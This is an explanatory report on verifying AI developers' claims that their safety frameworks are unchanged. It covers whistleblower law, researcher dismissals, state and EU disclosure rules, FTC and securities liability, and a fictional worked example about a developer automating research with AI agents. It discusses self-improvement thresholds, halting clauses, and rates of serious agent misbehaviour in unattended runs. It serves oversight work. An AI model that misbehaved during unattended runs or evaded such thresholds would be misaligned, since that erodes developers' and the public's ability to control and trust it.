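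The act protects covered employees when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate, but not when they tell journalists or outside evaluators. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Staff in other jobs have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

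A resignation alone is weak evidence, because people also leave for money, exhaustion or a better offer. It becomes useful when the person gives a first-hand reason that others could check. After stepping down as a leader of OpenAI's superalignment team in May 2024, Jan Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Leike's account supports the anonymous reports about the 20% pledge, though it doesn't say what percentage the team received.

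Silence from former staff is even weaker evidence that safety policy is unchanged. In the same month, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements could cost people their vested equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never taken anyone's equity back. Until then, outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were quiet because they had no complaints or because they feared losing their equity.

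On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak, reportedly told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

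Both accounts could be largely true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important. To settle the matter, an outsider would need to know what the rule was at the time, what the researchers shared, whether METR was already cleared to receive it, and how OpenAI had treated similar lapses by people in other teams. OpenAI has kept working with METR, which suggests that it didn't object to contact with METR as such, but that doesn't show which side is right.

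The dismissals affect how to read later evidence, whoever was right. If staff now think that talking to an evaluator could end their careers, fewer problems will reach evaluators, and a report that found none is less reassuring. OpenAI's November rules on employee discussions could help by clarifying what staff may say, but they could also deter the informal warnings that evaluators most need. It would be useful to ask OpenAI how many employees outside the approved list have spoken to an assessor since the program began.

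### What the law requires when a policy changes

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Duty when the framework changes | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material modification | Closely modelled on California's after amendments | Write a changelog of how and why, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days |
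| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |

SB 53's main duties apply to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year.

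The act also bans two kinds of statement that matter for continuity claims. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about how they implement their frameworks or whether they comply with them. Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption doesn't cover a spokesperson who says "our safety policy is unchanged" knowing that it's false, but it probably covers one who checked with the right people and turned out to be wrong.

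Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted text for five years, so a regulator may later be able to read the redacted parts.

In California, the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex had led to no public finding by late July 2026. Even if a fine were certain, it would be small compared with what a developer could gain. In the earlier example, where a false assurance wins a $100 million contract, a single $1 million penalty would take away 1% of the gain. The EU's maximum fine is much larger. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, it would be $600 million, enough to outweigh the gain if the chance of paying it exceeds one in six. But the Commission has had the power to fine these developers only since August, and it may impose less than the maximum.

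New York's law requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law's effect on claims that safety policy is unchanged will depend on whether that office has the staff to compare what developers file with what they do.

The EU Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months. The public sees less of the result than the AI Office does, because signatories are asked to publish only a summary of their framework, and only where that is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

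### A duty to list each change

A developer can justify changing its framework without identifying the commitments that changed. For example, a company could truthfully write that it had "simplified its governance to reflect experience" without saying that an outside review had become optional. The EU's changelog comes closer to identifying them because it must explain how the framework changed, but Zhu argues that a line naming only a class of commitments would meet this requirement. Such lines accounted for about a third of the material changes in his study.

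Zhu proposes that developers be required to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Under this rule, Microsoft's vague entry on its review timetable would read roughly, "We weakened our commitment to review this framework from at least every six months to at least every twelve months."

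Listing every material change would take a developer little work. Anthropic's version 3.0 had 86, the most in any revision Zhu traced. At 40 words each, a full list would run to about 3,400 words, a quarter of the length of Anthropic's published explanation of that revision. The people who drafted the changes also know where they are, so they wouldn't have to search for them as an outsider does.

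The harder problem is that the developer would decide which changes are material. SB 53 uses the phrase "material modification" without defining it, and a company could sincerely regard deleting a footnote as tidying. Zhu says a redline would satisfy the duty mechanically, but warns that developers might comply in form alone by leaving the material edits unflagged. It would be better to require both a redline and a list of material changes, because the list shows what the developer thinks changed and the redline lets others find what it missed. Regulators should also require developers to keep old versions online, since Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog for three texts that the public can no longer read.

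A listing duty would also miss changes that don't alter the text. OpenAI's narrower reading of its cybersecurity clause changed no words in the framework, so there would have been nothing to list. The duty could be broadened to cover published interpretations and commitments that move to another document. Developers might respond to the duty by writing shorter, vaguer frameworks, with fewer commitments to report on. That risk already exists wherever a law makes companies follow their own promises, and the usual remedy is to set minimum contents for a framework.

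On balance, the proposal is good because it would take little effort and targets a gap that Zhu has measured. It may not need new legislation in Europe, since the AI Office already receives every update and could ask signatories to explain "how" for each commitment. Customers can ask for the same explanations in a contract.

### Consumer protection

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices in almost any industry, including AI. It doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive, only that a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their choices.

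One of the FTC's older cases resembles a silent policy change. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading courses, had promised not to rent out customers' personal information. It began renting it out in 2003, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow the practice and applied the new terms to people who had signed up under the old ones. The FTC objected to the broken promise, the retroactive change and the failure to notify customers. Gateway settled in 2004 and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

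The sum was small because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It relies instead on an order that makes later violations expensive. Facebook, for example, paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaching a 2012 order. The FTC would also have to show that ordinary customers cared about a safety framework's wording when they chose a product, which is hard because the framework is about catastrophes. This should be easier to show for an assurance on a sales page than for a footnote on model evaluations.

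The FTC is investigating possible consumer protection violations by AI developers and has reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported later in October that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic executives. An investigation can put executives under oath about matters that a press office would decline to discuss, though it does not establish that a violation occurred.

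States have similar laws. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The suits don't concern OpenAI's safety framework, but they may show how specific a safety claim must be for a court to hold a developer to it.

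### Securities law and Anthropic's listing

Investors can sue over false or misleading statements that matter to the value of their shares. Courts usually dismiss claims based on vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, because a sentence such as "we are committed to safety" is hard to prove false and a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on it. A factual claim such as "we test every model before release" can be proved false, and a reasonable investor could rely on it.

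A case about a continuity claim by Google's parent company, Alphabet, shows the difference. In 2018 Google discovered a flaw that had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+, and didn't announce it. Alphabet then told investors in two quarterly reports that there had been no material changes to the risks it had described earlier. In 2021 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, let investors sue over those statements but upheld the dismissal of claims about Alphabet's more general remarks, many of which were vague commitments that companies commonly make. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle, so no jury decided whether it had misled anyone.

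In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a pure omission can't support a claim under the main rule against securities fraud, although a half-truth can. A developer that drops a safety test and tells investors nothing may therefore escape liability under that rule, but if it tells them that its testing is the same as before, they can challenge that statement.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Investors who can trace their shares to the offering can sue the company over a material misstatement in the offering documents without proving that it intended to deceive. Anthropic must also file regular public reports, including updates when the risks it has described change materially, and readers can compare these dated statements with its safety policy. Federal law protects employees of listed companies from retaliation for reporting suspected securities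 fraud, whether or not their jobs involve catastrophic risk.

Those duties protect investors, whose interests can differ from the public's. A weaker safeguard might save money and raise the share price, and then shareholders would have no loss to sue over. Lawyers also tend to fill risk disclosures with statements about what "may" happen, which are true in almost any circumstances. The fraud rules apply to OpenAI when it sells shares, but because it is still private, it doesn't have to file the public reports that would let an outsider compare its statements each quarter.

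## Combining the evidence on one announcement

This example is fictional. On 12 October 2026, an AI developer called Larkfield announces a program in which AI agents will propose, run and analyse most of its experiments on new models. The announcement includes the sentence "Our safety framework has not changed." A hospital group that buys Larkfield's models wants to know how far it can rely on that statement.

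Real developers are heading the same way. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists an automated AI researcher as one of the company's main goals. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI says its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do.

### The clauses and the dates

Larkfield's framework copies the provisions on AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework:

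| Provision | Condition | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | The model helps as much as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| Critical threshold | The model is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until the developer has specified adequate safeguards |
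| Testing | The framework covers the agent, even if only staff use it | Run automated tests before use and report to the internal safety panel |
| Publication | The developer makes a "major deployment" | Publish the results and the reasons for going ahead |

Larkfield's unchanged policy would preserve less if it had copied Anthropic's framework instead. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic then commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap. It doesn't commit to halt, apart from some promises that depend on its competitors.

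Larkfield's sentence doesn't include a starting date for "not changed", so the hospital picks 3 March 2026, when Larkfield released the model the hospital now uses and published its system card. The hospital then checks each of the four senses of "unchanged" separately and marks it as confirmed, contradicted or unknown.

### Text and reading

Checking the text takes less than an hour. The framework the hospital saved in March has the same hash as the file on Larkfield's site on 12 October. The hospital also checks the companion document that Larkfield wrote for regulators, because the program may come under a different heading there. (OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for instance, has a risk tier for loss of control but none named after self-improvement.) The companion document matches too, so the finding on text is *confirmed* and needs no probability estimate.

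The reading is less comfortable for Larkfield. In the March system card, it judged whether its model was High by measuring how much the model helped the researchers who used it. In a technical note published with the October announcement, it spreads the help across all its researchers and concludes that the new agents are below High. Of its 400 researchers, 40 work in the program, and each gets as much help as five assistants would give:

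March method: (40 × 5) ÷ 40 = 5 assistants per researcher, well above the threshold of 1

October method: (40 × 5) ÷ 400 = 0.5 assistants per researcher, below the threshold

The finding on reading is *contradicted* because Larkfield now reaches a different result for the same agents under the same wording, and so escapes a duty to strengthen its security. This holds even if the new interpretation is the better one. The October reading may be closer to the wording than the March one, since the clause refers to "every" researcher, but it would let Larkfield keep almost any model below High by giving it to fewer people.

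Real thresholds allow this kind of dispute. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing a "superhuman research-scientist" from today's models, which already outperform people at some narrow tasks.

### Practice, with numbers

The hospital next asks whether Larkfield still tests every covered agent before its staff use it. A spokesperson told a reporter that Larkfield tests its agents exactly as it did in March. An outside evaluator with access to company records picked ten of the program's agents at random and found a dated test report for each.

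To combine the evidence, the hospital needs a starting estimate. Nobody has measured how often developers change their practice while the text stays the same, so the hospital uses a figure about wording instead. Across the twelve revisions that Zhu traced, 43% of existing commitments were unchanged.

Suppose that 90% of developers whose policy is unchanged would give a bare assurance like the spokesperson's, and that 60% of those whose policy has changed would give one too. Both percentages are illustrative. The second should be fairly high, because a false assurance costs little unless someone is likely to expose it. Out of 100 commitments:

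Unchanged, with an assurance: 90% × 43 ≈ 39

Changed, with an assurance: 60% × 57 ≈ 34

Chance that a commitment with an assurance is unchanged: 39 ÷ (39 + 34) ≈ 53%

The spokesperson's statement has a 90% probability if the policy is unchanged and a 60% probability if it has changed, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The statement therefore raises the probability that the hospital's policy is unchanged only a little, from 43% to 53%.

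The evaluator's check is stronger, because a developer can't easily fake reports that someone else picks at random. If Larkfield still tests every agent, the evaluator was bound to find ten reports. If it now tests only five agents in six, the chance of finding ten is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. The evidence is therefore about six times likelier under continuity. The easiest way to apply a ratio is to turn the starting chance into odds, multiply, and turn the result back into a chance:

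Starting odds: 43 ÷ 57 ≈ 0.75

After the check: 0.75 × 6 ≈ 4.5

As a chance: 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 1) ≈ 82%

A starting chance of 43% is probably too pessimistic for Larkfield. It comes from periods when developers were revising their frameworks, but Larkfield's text hasn't changed since March. For a period with no known revision, 80% is a better starting point, although it's a guess.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 43% | Starting from 80% |
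|---|---|---|---|
| Spokesperson's assurance | 1.5 | 53% | 86% |
| Evaluator's check | 6 | 82% | 96% |
| Both | 9 | 87% | 97% |

The last row assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, which is true if the evaluator read the reports but not if it relied on what the company said about them.

Before starting the check, the hospital decided to write "confirmed" only if the chance reached 95% from both starting points. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but fixing it early keeps the hospital from adjusting it to suit the result. With both pieces of evidence, the chance is 87% from one starting point and 97% from the other, so the finding on practice is *unknown*, though fairly close to confirmed. The lower figure would reach 95% if the evaluator picked six more agents at random and found a report for each.

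The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption of five agents in six. If Larkfield had stopped testing only one agent in twenty, the evaluator would still have found ten reports about 60% of the time. The ratio would then be only 1.7, and the check alone would raise the probability from 43% to 56%. Ten clean reports are good evidence against a large cut in testing, but only slightly better evidence than the spokesperson's word against a small one. They also don't show whether the tests became shorter or easier.

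### Protection

Larkfield announced that unattended agent runs will rise from 2,000 to 20,000 a month. If the rate of serious misbehaviour per run stays the same, incidents will increase tenfold. The rate would have to fall by 90% to keep the total level. That could happen, but Larkfield hasn't published a rate for either month. The finding on protection is *unknown*, and the hospital has more reason to worry here.

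The clauses are part of the reason. At High, the self-improvement provisions require only better security. OpenAI does require safeguards against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use, but it lists them under cybersecurity. The halting clause may also take effect late, because it applies only after a speed-up has lasted "several months". OpenAI's example of such a speed-up is a new generation in four weeks. If "several months" means twelve weeks, three generations would arrive before the clause applied. The superhuman-researcher test is supposed to give earlier warning, so its lack of a definition matters.

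Self-improvement has also had the least outside evidence. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, it was the only tracked category without an external evaluator in the GPT-5.5 system card, while biology had two and cybersecurity had three.

### Common errors

Three newspapers repeat the spokesperson's statement. Their articles all have the same source as the original, so the hospital's estimate should stay at 53%. If the hospital counted the statement and the three articles as four separate assurances, it would multiply the odds by 1.5 four times and reach 79%, nearly the level the estimate reaches after the evaluator's check.

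Larkfield hasn't published a system card for the program, but that doesn't prove it skipped the tests. In the framework, Larkfield promises results only for a "major deployment" and doesn't say whether an internal program is one. Suppose that 80% of developers with unchanged practice would publish nothing in this situation, compared with 90% of those whose practice had changed. The missing card would then lower the probability that Larkfield's practice is unchanged from 82% to 80%.

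A firm duty to publish would make the same silence much more informative. Anthropic, for example, has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than any it has publicly analysed. Suppose that under such a clause, 5% of developers with unchanged practice would publish nothing, compared with 50% of those whose practice had changed. A missing document would then lower the probability of unchanged practice from 82% to 31%. However, Anthropic's 30 days start from a decision that outsiders may not hear about.

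Another mistake is to treat an open amendment as a sign of bad faith. Anthropic described its threshold for automated research partly in terms of compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. The two differ because doubling the input to research doesn't necessarily double the output. In April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the rate of progress.

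In July Anthropic made a more contentious change, saying that constant or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. In a hypothetical case where progress would have fallen to half its usual pace but AI tools brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled the pace without crossing the threshold.

A critic could fairly call that a weakening. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to capture the start of a dramatic acceleration, and if other factors keep slowing progress, the overall trend may well continue instead of accelerating. Whether or not that reason is persuasive, Anthropic published it along with the change. If Larkfield had done the same with its High threshold, the hospital would still have had to mark the text as contradicted, but would have had more reason to trust Larkfield's next announcement.

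The last error is to give one verdict for all four questions. Larkfield told the truth about the policy's text but changed the standard by reading that text differently. Averaging these findings into "mostly unchanged" would be worse than reporting either one alone, because a hospital that mainly cares about testing would learn nothing from it.

### A model finding

The written finding can be short. It needs to include the exact claim, the dates compared, a mark for each question with the evidence for it, and anything that would change the answer.

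**Claim:** "Our safety framework has not changed" (Larkfield, 12 October 2026; invented example)

**Compared with:** 3 March 2026

**Date of finding:** 5 November 2026

| Question | Finding | Evidence | Reopen when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Confirmed | The framework and its companion document have the same hashes as in March | Larkfield posts a new file |
| Reading | Contradicted | The March system card and the October technical note measure the High threshold differently | Larkfield returns to the March method or amends the clause |
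| Practice | Unknown, probably unchanged (87% to 97%, on illustrative likelihoods) | One spokesperson's assurance, and test reports for ten agents that an evaluator picked at random | The evaluator reports on at least six more agents |
| Protection | Unknown | Ten times as many unattended runs, with no published rate of misbehaviour | Larkfield publishes the rate or discloses an incident |

The question for Larkfield is whether the new agents would be rated High under the method it used in March and, if so, whether they have the security controls that High requires.

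**Reopen everything:** on 12 April 2027, or as soon as Larkfield says that it is rewriting its framework.

The hospital shouldn't wait for the rewritten text to appear, because practice can change first, as it did at OpenAI in August.
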